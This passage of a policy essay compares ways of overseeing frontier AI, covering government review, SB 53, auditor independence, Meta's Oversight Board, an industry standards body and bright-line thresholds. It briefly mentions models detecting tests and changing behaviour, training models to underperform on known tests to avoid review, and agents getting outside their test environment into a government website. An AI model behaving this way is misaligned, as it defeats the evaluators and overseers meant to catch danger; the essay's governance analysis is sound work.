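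Even if the courts accepted the department's reading, the order would be an awkward way to stop a dangerous model. It affected American users only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. A developer that checked every user's nationality could have kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to misuse the model, and kept training its next model with American staff.

The threat may still work. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the executive order. A developer that reads this as a warning would be unwise to treat the review as entirely voluntary. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies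 instead of funding more enforcement.

### Secret or published rules

Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a transparent and fair process. The review under the executive order has moved away from transparency. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the White House says it will keep the framework secret, and the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

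Some of this secrecy has good security reasons. A realistic test of cyber ability may contain software flaws that nobody has repaired, and publishing it would reveal them to attackers. Developers that knew the questions could also train a model to do badly on them and so avoid review. The government needs developers to share trade secrets, and they will do so more readily if officials keep those secrets confidential.

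Secrecy also lets governments act quickly. In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's case for the June order is that officials who fear a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities should stop access first and settle the technical merits later. If they had to announce their concerns and wait for a reply, an attacker could act in the meantime.

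De Mooy accepts that the government should review such models before release and classify some of the technical detail, but she objects that everything else is secret too. She points out that for decades the government published the key lengths that triggered export controls on encryption, while keeping its own methods of assessment classified. She wants the government to publish the kinds of ability that bring a model under review, and to set a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power. Officials would choose from a fixed list of outcomes, from approval to restriction, and give written reasons. A developer could appeal to another authority, and the public would see yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, for how long, and with what result.

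The comparison with encryption is limited because anyone can count the bits in a key, but a developer that cannot see a test for hacking ability cannot easily tell whether its model crosses the threshold. De Mooy suggests pairing classified tests with a public screen, such as the amount of computing used in training, which a developer would know before training began. She admits that this amount is a poor guide to danger, because better algorithms and later training can make a model more capable without much extra computing.

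Her other requests are harder to refuse on security grounds. A deadline reveals nothing about how to attack a computer network, and neither does a yearly count of decisions. Written reasons could reveal something, but officials could give them to the developer in confidence. Anthropic would then have been able to test the government's claim about Fable in June. The same goes for the criteria by which officials choose who gets a model early. De Mooy says that roughly 100 organisations had such access by August, with no published rules of eligibility, which leaves companies outside the group unable to tell whether they lost out for reasons of security or of influence. (Whether a model should be free to go out when officials run out of time is a harder question, since a slow review doesn't make a dangerous model safe.)

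The need to act quickly is a good reason to allow an emergency order, but it weakens each day the order lasts. By the second week of the June shutdown, officials had had time to write down their findings.

### What California can enforce under SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. California's attorney general can sue over violations, and courts can impose penalties of up to $1 million for each one. Violations include failing to publish or update the framework, according to the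 law firm Steptoe.

None of this lets the state approve or block a release. In the invented case, releasing the model would comply with the developer's framework. If the model scored 52% and the developer released it without the safeguards it had promised, the attorney general could sue. But the developer set its own limit, and a rival that had set its limit at 60% could lawfully release the same model. The penalty is also small for a company with billions in revenue, unless the state can show many violations.

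The law's supporters see it mainly as a way to learn about the risks. When it passed, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presented its disclosure rules as a way to generate evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, develops the argument. Legislators risk locking in poor rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. So the state trusts developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims.

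Critics doubt that the state can check whether companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to do so, which leaves the attorney general to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The Carnegie report partly concedes this, saying that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI and ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. The state also has to decide which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks must be. These choices matter elsewhere because New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI, but the report calls for more checking, which a developer seeking lighter rules would be unlikely to want.

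For now, California's best chance of changing how a developer tests its models may be its November suit against OpenAI, brought under state laws other than SB 53. If the state wins, a judge could order the company to change its practices, which would achieve more than a fine for breaking a published framework.

### Testing in Britain and regulation in Australia

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models, often before release. It relies on developers' agreement to do this, and no statute lets it block a model or order a delay. It makes no binding decisions, so developers have nothing to appeal.

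The institute has nevertheless had access to models that regulators with more authority have not. In May 2026 it was the only public body in Europe to have tested Claude Mythos Preview directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the model without getting access. Anthropic also says that the institute helped test Fable's safeguards before that model's release. Developers may be more willing to give access to an evaluator that cannot punish them, but they can also withdraw that access or release a model against the evaluator's advice. The Commission has been able to require access since August, so it no longer has to rely on developers' goodwill.

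Access may not be enough for either body. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of overseeing AI and ranks the British institute among those with the largest gap between what the systems can do and what their overseers can judge. Recent models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, so an evaluator with full access could still reach the wrong conclusion. The ranking is Rost's own judgement, and he offers his findings as hypotheses. But the problem would be as serious for a regulator that relied on test results as for an institute that only reports them.

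The Australian government plans to add enforcement to testing. On 10 November 2026 it announced that it would legislate for a new regulator of frontier AI companies, which would work with the Australian AI Safety Institute. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to keep their systems secure throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and adapt to new standards. The regulator could seek "significant penalties" from companies that failed to comply. The government published no draft law, start date or threshold for which companies the law would cover. It also did not say whether the regulator could halt a release, or who would hear an appeal.

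The same day, the government released the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents had got into a government health website, and called the company's disclosure of the incident inadequate. It has left open whether a regulator could use a company's own incident report to punish it. A parliamentary committee recommended expanding the limits on such use to encourage early reporting. The government did not mention these limits in its announcement, but it accepted a recommendation from the review to explore something similar. Companies that fear punishment may report less, but a promise not to use their reports could make penalties harder to impose in the worst cases. Virkkunen's reliance on the press suggests that a legal duty to report is not enough by itself.

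### Powers in force, powers used and proposals

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Body | Powers in force | Powers used | Proposed or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's AI Office | Demand information and access to models; require fixes; restrict EU sales; impose fines | Information requests | Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
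| US agencies under Executive Order 14409 | Test models that developers submit; no power to block | Informal reviews; a White House request that limited GPT-5.6 | A draft federal bill on transparency, audits and security tests |
| US Commerce Department | Require export licences; application to online use of a model is legally doubtful | Order of 12 June against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lifted on 30 June | Further rules on frontier releases, which Kessler expects |
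| California's attorney general | Sue over breaches of SB 53, for up to $1 million each | Suit against OpenAI under other state laws | An injunction against OpenAI, if the court grants one |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models by agreement; no power to block | Tests of Mythos Preview and of Fable 5's safeguards | None covered here |
| Australia's planned regulator | None | None | Six duties with penalties; coverage, start date and any power to halt a release are undecided |

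## Can a body paid for by the industry be independent?

Public overseers of AI are short of staff, and some can examine a model only if its developer agrees. Developers have plenty of money and employ many of the specialists, so several plans would have the industry pay for its own oversight. Industry funding need not ruin an overseer's independence. Many bank supervisors are funded by a levy that banks must pay even when they dislike a supervisor's findings. Independence is at risk when a developer can punish an overseer for an unwelcome decision or keep it from getting the information it needs to decide.

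### Four tests of independence

Rosenbacke and colleagues would check a supervisor's independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and "who pays the pension". These are good questions, but a developer that cannot fire its supervisor may still have picked a friendly one, or may show it only the good results. It therefore also helps to ask who appoints the supervisor and who controls the information it sees.

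Suppose an outside reviewer is inclined to recommend the 60-day delay for the hypothetical model that scored 48% against a limit of 50%. If the developer pays the reviewer by annual contract, the reviewer knows it may lose next year's contract by recommending the delay. If the developer appoints the reviewer, it can choose someone who already believes such delays are a waste of time and will sincerely say so. The power to dismiss the reviewer can act as a threat even if the developer never uses it. A developer that controls the information can also hand over the test run that scored 48% and leave out another that scored 53%, in which case even a reviewer with a guaranteed salary and a job for life might approve the release.

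Few bodies pass or fail the four tests outright. One of the stricter arrangements that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite is at NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that astronauts' lives depend on. Passing all four tests would not make a body competent or give it the power to stop a release.

### Capture and the choice of auditor

An overseer is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees. Overseers may hope for a job at the company later, or rely on its staff to explain the technology and gradually come to see problems as the staff do. Bribes are rarely needed. Capture can also produce strict rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often want regulation because it keeps out competitors. A large AI developer might welcome an expensive audit that a small one could not afford.

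When companies choose their own auditors, oversight can weaken even if every auditor starts out honest. In a hypothetical case, a contract is worth $10 million to an auditor over the next few years, and an unwelcome report creates a 50% chance of losing the client. Reporting honestly then costs the auditor $5 million on average. If the auditor softens the report, there is a 2% chance that the truth comes out, which would cost it $100 million in lawsuits and lost business, so the average cost is $2 million. Softening the report therefore saves the auditor $3 million on average. An auditor with scruples may refuse, but will lose clients to those that don't, so over time the lenient firms end up with most of the work.

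In this example, honesty would be the cheaper choice if the chance of exposure were above 5%. Someone other than the client could also assign the auditors, so that an unwelcome report would not put the contract at risk.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested changes to how auditors are chosen and paid in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual arrangement, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were much less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together,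 it can't show how much random assignment did by itself. Remeasuring a chimney's emissions is also easier than checking an auditor's opinion of an AI developer's safeguards. Still, the results are strong evidence that who picks and pays auditors affects what they report.

The best-known failure of an auditor paid by its client is Arthur Andersen's. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen soon collapsed as a result. Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had good reason to protect its reputation. But the account mattered far more to the partners and the Houston office that handled it. In 2002 Congress required independent directors to choose the auditor,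 banned many kinds of consulting for audit clients, and created a board to inspect auditors, funded mainly by a levy on listed companies.

The failure in the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX had more to do with information than with who funded the regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees, who acted on its behalf while Boeing paid and managed them. During development, Boeing made a flight-control system called MCAS considerably more powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn the full extent of the change. The system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing neither funded the FAA nor chose its officials, so a public regulator can be independent of a company in payment, appointment and dismissal and still fail if it relies on that company to identify the risks.

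### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the longest trial of outside arbitration over a technology company. Meta, then called Facebook, published the Board's charter in 2019, and the Board began accepting cases in October 2020. It decides whether particular posts should stay on Meta's platforms. Users can appeal to it after exhausting Meta's own process, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board picks cases it considers difficult and likely to matter to many other users. A panel of members decides each full case and publishes its reasons. The Board had received more than a million appeals by the end of 2021 and published 20 decisions that year, so nearly everyone who appeals gets no hearing. The decisions are meant to lead Meta to treat similar posts in the same way.

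Under the Board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to respond publicly to recommendations about its policies. In 2023, the Board reviewed a Facebook video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta had left the video up. It took the video down when the Board ordered it to, but declined the Board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months.

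*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026, and that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations "either whole or in part". Yoshino and Lemos are both members of the Board, and the percentage is the Board's own count, which does not distinguish a rewritten policy from a small partial concession. Even so, Meta seems to have acted on most of the recommendations, although it was free to ignore them all.

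Meta's compliance with the Oversight Board's binding rulings is limited evidence that AI developers would comply with similar ones, because restoring or removing one post costs Meta almost nothing. A developer ordered to hold back a frontier model for 60 days could lose a great deal of revenue and its lead over a rival. In Meta's system, a decision of that size would probably count as policy, on which the Board can only advise.

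Meta's Oversight Board has reasonably independent funding. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022, so it can't take money back after a ruling it dislikes. But the trust will eventually run down, and Meta decides whether to refill it. Meta picked the first co-chairs and chose the other initial members with them. The Board then took over most of the selection. Meta also appointed the trustees, who can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how the member decided a case.

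Access to information is the Board's weakest point. When it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions, of which Facebook refused to answer seven and only partly answered two. Later that year, after the *Wall Street Journal* revealed how a programme called cross-check gave prominent users special treatment, the Board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about it. The Board cannot search Meta's systems or compel testimony, so it may have to rely on journalists to discover what it wasn't told.

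The Board judges cases by Meta's own rules and values and by international human rights law, chiefly the protection of free expression in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under that treaty, a restriction on speech must be based on clear rules, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. The treaty binds governments, so the Board relies on Meta's commitment to respect human rights to apply it to a company. Yoshino and Lemos value this body of law because Meta cannot rewrite it, and they think AI companies should also accept some outside standard. Courts and UN bodies have spent decades working out what free expression requires in hard cases, but no similar body of work exists on how large a chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is acceptable for a given benefit. An AI board could use human rights law to explain why the victims' interests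 count, but it would need another source to decide how much risk a benefit justifies.

Meta can also change the rules under which the Board works. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct without first asking for the Board's opinion. In April the Board criticised Meta for making the changes hastily and said the company had not said publicly whether it had assessed their effect on human rights. The changes were already in force by then, and the Board could do little more than recommend that Meta assess and report on the damage.

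A group calling itself the Real Facebook Oversight Board formed in 2020, before Meta's official Oversight Board had heard a case, and argued that the official Board's remit was too narrow and its start too slow. The Board deals mainly with individual posts, while many of Meta's critics are more worried about the ranking systems that determine which posts people see. Other critics suspect that the Board makes Meta look accountable and so weakens the case for regulation. That is hard to test, but Europe passed a strict law on online platforms after the Board had begun work.

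Yoshino and Lemos concede that the Oversight Board is "far from perfect", but they think AI companies should copy much of its structure. They want independent bodies that judge specific decisions against a company's stated values and publish their reasons. These bodies would have irrevocable funding, a duty to act within a defined remit, and members from around the world on fixed, staggered terms. A member could be removed only for misconduct or something similarly serious. The company would have to respond publicly to both rulings and advice. They consider Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust innovative but nearly opaque because its governing agreement is secret, and they also criticize its one-year terms for trustees. The Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to people building AI, followed in October.

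The members have an interest in recommending their own institution, since its standing would rise if AI companies imitated it. The features they list are still sensible, and several correct weaknesses in the Trust. But the members don't say whether a binding decision could stop a model from being trained or released. They also say that oversight has to come before a catastrophe, whereas their own Board mostly reviews decisions that Meta has already made. Nobody can recall the weights of a published model the way Meta can restore a post it wrongly took down. Full coverage would be easier with AI, though, because frontier releases are so few that a board could review every one.

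### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry-wide body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for a US organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He wanted industry to provide most of the organisation's funding so that it could pay for top specialists and enough computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms and is funded mostly by their fees and fines.

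Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that month that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. The plan stalled. According to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to find agreement within the industry before the government got involved. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It had not publicly launched by early December.

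The authority would support outside testing before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and define how companies should keep their voluntary safety commitments, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The founders disagree about whether it should test models itself. Some think CAISI, the government's testing centre, lacks the resources to test thoroughly. Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* notes that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers, so it isn't clear that it could stop anything.

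Brokers fund FINRA, but it has safeguards that the AI plan leaves out. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join by law, and a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its decisions, and can remove its officers. FINRA's board also has more public members than industry ones. Brokers therefore can't shut FINRA down when they dislike its decisions, whereas an AI developer could presumably leave a voluntary authority as soon as it objected to the developer's model.

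(FINRA has had failures too. It and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, and Madoff had once sat on the predecessor's board. The SEC missed the fraud as well, with public money and repeated warnings.)

The authority's funding would be safer than that of an auditor with only one client, since no single developer could cut it off if the others kept paying. The three founders could cut it off together, however, and they also seem to control the appointments. Their working group considered Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, for chair, and officials from both the Trump and Biden administrations for chief executive. Two people on the reported list of scientific advisers show how small the field is. Beth Barnes founded METR, one of the evaluators now working at OpenAI, and the authority would set qualifications for evaluators.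 Paul Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's non-profit. Neither fact suggests bad faith, but to look independent the authority would need strict rules on when such advisers step aside. 李 reports that the companies had not yet approached some of the candidates. No rules on dismissal or access to information are public.

Competitors worry about capture of the kind Stigler described. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The authority would decide which models need evaluation, and 李 writes that Meta and many open-model developers were not expected to be included in the first round. That spares them some expense but leaves them out while their rivals write standards that may later apply to them.

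Competition law may limit the authority even if its founders mean well. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement among laboratories to slow development could look like competitors agreeing to restrict output. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Current and former officials quoted there think genuine cooperation on safety is already legal. On that view, shared test methods are probably legal. A committee of three rivals that ordered a fourth to hold back its model would be much harder to defend. This is another reason to want a public agency behind any power to give such orders.

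The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that a FINRA-style regulator's success would depend on design choices made at the start. The founders have since made one of the largest of those choices by deciding to go without government oversight for now, though some of their representatives still hope to add it later.

### Private verifiers

Other proposals would create a market of government-approved private overseers. In Ball's 2025 framework, the government licenses private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Developers join voluntarily, and in return the law protects them from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. An early version of California's SB 813 would similarly have let the state's attorney general designate the private bodies and given certified developers a defence against certain claims.

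Both plans let the developer choose its verifier, which encourages verifiers to compete by being lenient. The main protection is that the state can withdraw the licence of a verifier that approves everything. That increases the penalty for getting caught, like the $100 million in the invented example. But the threat only works if officials can tell when a verifier has been too lenient, and a shortage of public expertise was one of the reasons for using private verifiers. A government could manage with fewer experts if they only re-checked a sample of the verifiers' work, roughly as the researchers did in Gujarat.

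As drafted, AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol in a public state register and given people a way to report misconduct. A register could show that a firm had approved every model it reviewed, though it would not stop a developer from hiring that firm. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either California bill in making audits compulsory. Tam reports in *United States* that it will require developers to have their compliance independently audited every year from 2028. If a developer wrote its own safety framework, such an audit can establish whether it kept its promises but not whether they were adequate.

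On 3 December, the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They must therefore choose an auditor a month before the standards it will check are due. If each company picks its own auditor, as the wording suggests, the accord repeats the arrangement that failed at Enron, without the law Congress passed afterwards.

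According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic wants a federal law to address what it calls "evaluator shopping". The law would make large developers hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, presumably apart from the fee, and a system would rate evaluators and assign them to developers. Assignment is the important part, and the Gujarat experiment supports it. Ratings would be harder to get right. If developers did the rating, lenient evaluators would score well, and if officials did it, they would need a way to know which evaluations had been correct.

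A market for private assessors may also be a poor fit for an industry this small. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) suggests that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than private assessors starting from scratch. Each developer would be about a fifth of an auditor's possible customers, which would give it unusual power over the auditor. The institute also warns that a government evaluator needs enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. The choice may depend on whether a government would rather pay for a testing agency or for the smaller staff needed to police private ones.

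### Embedded evaluators and a supervisor who can stop work

An embedded evaluator works inside the laboratory. Amodei's plan, as Holland & Knight describes it, would give organisations such as METR continuing, employee-like access to a company's systems, training processes and safety practices. This is the most promising way so far to get evaluators the information they need. An evaluator who works with the staff every day might come across a test run that the developer left out of its finished report, or hear that something is wrong before anyone has written it down.

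An evaluator has access only on the developer's terms, as OpenAI's restrictions on Apollo Research show. Developers also choose which organisations to admit, and can presumably decline to renew the arrangement. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Refusing payment reduces the financial pressure, but an evaluator whose work depends on being inside a laboratory still has a reason not to upset its host. Months of working closely with the staff could also lead it to see the risks as they do.

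Rosenbacke and colleagues propose to turn the evaluator into a supervisor. A team inside each laboratory would have the same access as an employee. The participating laboratories would pay into a common fund managed by an independent body, so none would be paying its own supervisor. A concern would go first to a named senior person at the laboratory, then to the board, and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. At the top, one person who did not report to the chief executive, and whom the laboratory could not dismiss, would be able to forbid actions on a published list. The list would cover starting a training run above a set amount of computing, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox.

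The design handles the questions of payment and dismissal well, and it gives evaluators a way to raise concerns. Bank supervisors have a similar series of increasingly strong measures, and they reportedly use the milder ones about a thousand times as often as the strongest. A laboratory has more reason to answer questions if it knows an order could follow. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can also delay a release, but it is less separate from the company.

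It is less clear who would appoint the independent body. If the laboratories did so together, the plan would share the main weakness of the Standards Authority, and if a government did, the arrangement would no longer be purely private. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a supervisor creates another problem like the one it is meant to solve, since it depends on the laboratory for information and outsiders may struggle to judge its work. A supervisor who could stop a training run could also stop one wrongly, at great cost. Because the arrangement would begin as a contract, a laboratory could negotiate a list of actions so narrow that it included nothing the laboratory planned to do.

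Amodei would have different bodies inspect models and decide whether to block them. His November proposals for legislation include embedded evaluators, independent safety testing and a government that can block models deemed unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A public authority would then answer for the decision to block a model, and a developer could not escape that decision by ending a contract. But the evaluators would depend on an agency that understood their warnings and was willing to act quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues' supervisor could start without waiting for Congress. A legislature could later give it legal force and public appointments, which is roughly how they expect it to develop.

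Even a supervisor with real power would depend heavily on how the list was drafted. Nobody at OpenAI decided to let its agents out of their test environment in 2026. A supervisor able to forbid only that decision could not have stopped the company from restarting its cyber evaluations in July, though it could have asked why the company thought restarting was safe. In the invented case, if the list used the developer's own limit of 50%, the supervisor could question the release of a model that scored 48% but could not order the 60-day delay.

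## When do bright-line rules work, and when do they fail?

If an oversight body can act only when a model crosses a fixed limit, its decisions depend on whoever chose the limit. Lawyers have long argued about when to fix limits in advance. They distinguish bright-line rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from standards, such as an instruction to drive safely, which require case-by-case balancing.

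### What a rule costs and what it saves

Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that the main difference is when somebody works out what the law requires. The author of a rule does most of that work once, before anyone acts. Under a standard, everyone who wants to comply must work it out or pay for advice, and a court must do so again in each dispute. A rule therefore costs more to write and less to use. Leaving aside mistakes, it pays if

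N × s > C

where N is the number of decisions the rule governs during its life, s is the saving per decision, and C is the extra cost of writing the rule.

Suppose a developer spends $6 million more on a precise limit for cyber ability than it would on a general promise to be careful, because it has to study possible attacks and build a test. Each decision then costs $500,000 less because staff run the test instead of arguing from scratch, so the rule breaks even after 12 decisions. At 10 decisions a year, a rule that lasts two years saves $10 million, which leaves the developer $4 million ahead. If new models make the test useless after one year, the rule saves only $5 million and the developer loses $1 million.

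| Invented case | Decisions | Total saving | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule lasts two years, 10 decisions a year | 20 | $10 million | $4 million gain |
| Rule lasts one year, 10 decisions a year | 10 | $5 million | $1 million loss |
| Rule lasts one year, 20 decisions a year | 20 | $10 million | $4 million gain |
| Rule lasts one year, five developers share it | 50 | $25 million | $19 million gain |

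Rapid change in AI makes rules go out of date sooner, but it can also increase the number of decisions to be made, as the third row shows. The last row shows an advantage of limits that several developers share, which is that the work of setting them is done only once.

Anthropic's safety framework gives some idea of how long real rules last. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the first version appeared in September 2023, the second in October 2024, and version 3.0 in February 2026, with version 3.4 in place by July. Some revisions leave the thresholds unchanged, so a particular limit may last longer than any one version of the document.

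Kaplow's argument suggests using bright-line rules for frequent decisions. Releases of frontier models are rare, but decisions about training and testing are much more common. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for alerts that a model may have crossed a critical security boundary. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, without first having to weigh the downsides of pausing. A rule like this could govern many decisions before it goes out of date, though staff must still judge what counts as a false alarm.

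### Harmless cases caught and harmful cases missed

Kaplow's formula, as simplified here, includes the cost of reaching decisions but not the harm from wrong ones. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer dealt with those mistakes in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule targets something easy to observe, such as a car's speed, because it usually indicates something that matters more, such as danger. Sometimes it doesn't, and the rule gives the wrong result. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses Schauer's terms for these errors. Most rules are both over-inclusive, catching harmless cases like a careful driver at 60 on an empty road, and under-inclusive, missing harmful ones like a driver doing 50 in fog.

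In the invented case, the limit is 50% and the model scores 48%, so the rule allows its release. If the true probability of serious misuse is 1.5%, the expected harm is 1.5 units and the 60-day delay would lose only 1, so the rule has allowed a release it should have delayed. Now suppose another model scores 52%, but its developer will offer it only to a few hospitals it has carefully vetted, and the probability of misuse is 0.2%. The rule delays this model, losing 1 unit to avert an expected harm of 0.2.

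Lowering the limit to 45% would catch the first model but might also catch harmless ones. Suppose ten models score between 45% and 50%. Three have a 2% chance of serious misuse, so delaying each gains 1 unit overall. The other seven have a 0.5% chance, so delaying each loses half a unit. The lower limit therefore gains 3 units and loses 3.5, which makes it slightly worse than the old one. If four of the ten were dangerous, it would be slightly better. The developer would need to know roughly how many dangerous models score just under its limit, but it will seldom have seen enough models to estimate this.

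It is tempting to keep the limit and make an exception whenever it gives a silly result. Schauer's reply is that a body which checks every case against the purpose of the rule is no longer following a rule. It is balancing, with the rule as a suggestion. To get the benefits of a rule, people have to accept some decisions that look wrong on their own facts. (A body might allow rare overrides with published reasons, which keeps part of the benefit.)

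That seems like a bad trade-off if the decision-maker is wise and well informed, but Schauer thought rules were valuable partly because they take power away from people who may be neither. An executive deciding whether a profitable model is too dangerous may be very well informed, but also has a strong interest in the answer.

### Limits set before the pressure arrives

A company may sincerely intend to hold back dangerous models and still expect its resolve to weaken later. Before training starts, it loses little by promising to wait for adequate safeguards. A year later, it has spent heavily on the model and a rival may be about to release one. Staff will find reasons to treat this model as an exception, and some will sincerely believe them. The company can guard against this by setting a limit early and making it hard to break. Economists use the same reasoning to defend independent central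 banks, because a government that has promised low inflation may be tempted to break its promise before an election.

Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such limits to the halts on stock exchanges, which were "written when everyone was calm". American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. They did so four times in March 2020, and nobody had to decide during the panic whether to halt trading. China had less success with a similar rule in January 2016. Investors seem to have sold faster as prices approached the limit, for fear of getting trapped, and the regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. People who can see a limit coming change their behaviour, and an AI developer might hurry to release a model before the next version crosses the limit.

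The halts in New York work partly because they stop every trader at once. A developer that stops alone is more like one trader who stops trading while the others continue. The comparison is therefore a better argument for industry-wide limits than for a promise by one company.

The commitment also has to be expensive to break. Suppose the 60-day delay would cost the developer $300 million in revenue, while abandoning its limit would cost it $50 million through bad publicity. The developer would save $250 million by abandoning the limit. California's penalties under SB 53 would hardly change that, and the developer could avoid them by first amending its safety framework, which the law allows if it publishes the change and a justification. If the developer had put down a $500 million deposit that it would lose by releasing early, keeping its promise would be cheaper.

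### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two tests. The first is whether the model, with tools but no human help, can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. The second is whether it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Once a model reaches that level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

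The framework did not specify those safeguards. Its examples, such as training a model to refuse requests and checking users' identities, were for the lower threshold, High. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. OpenAI had therefore defined fairly clearly when work had to stop, but not what would allow it to start again.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the threshold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company required its strictest security for work on Astra and extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI reported that eleven days later, a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold because they did not meet the new requirements. It estimated that monitoring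 used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.
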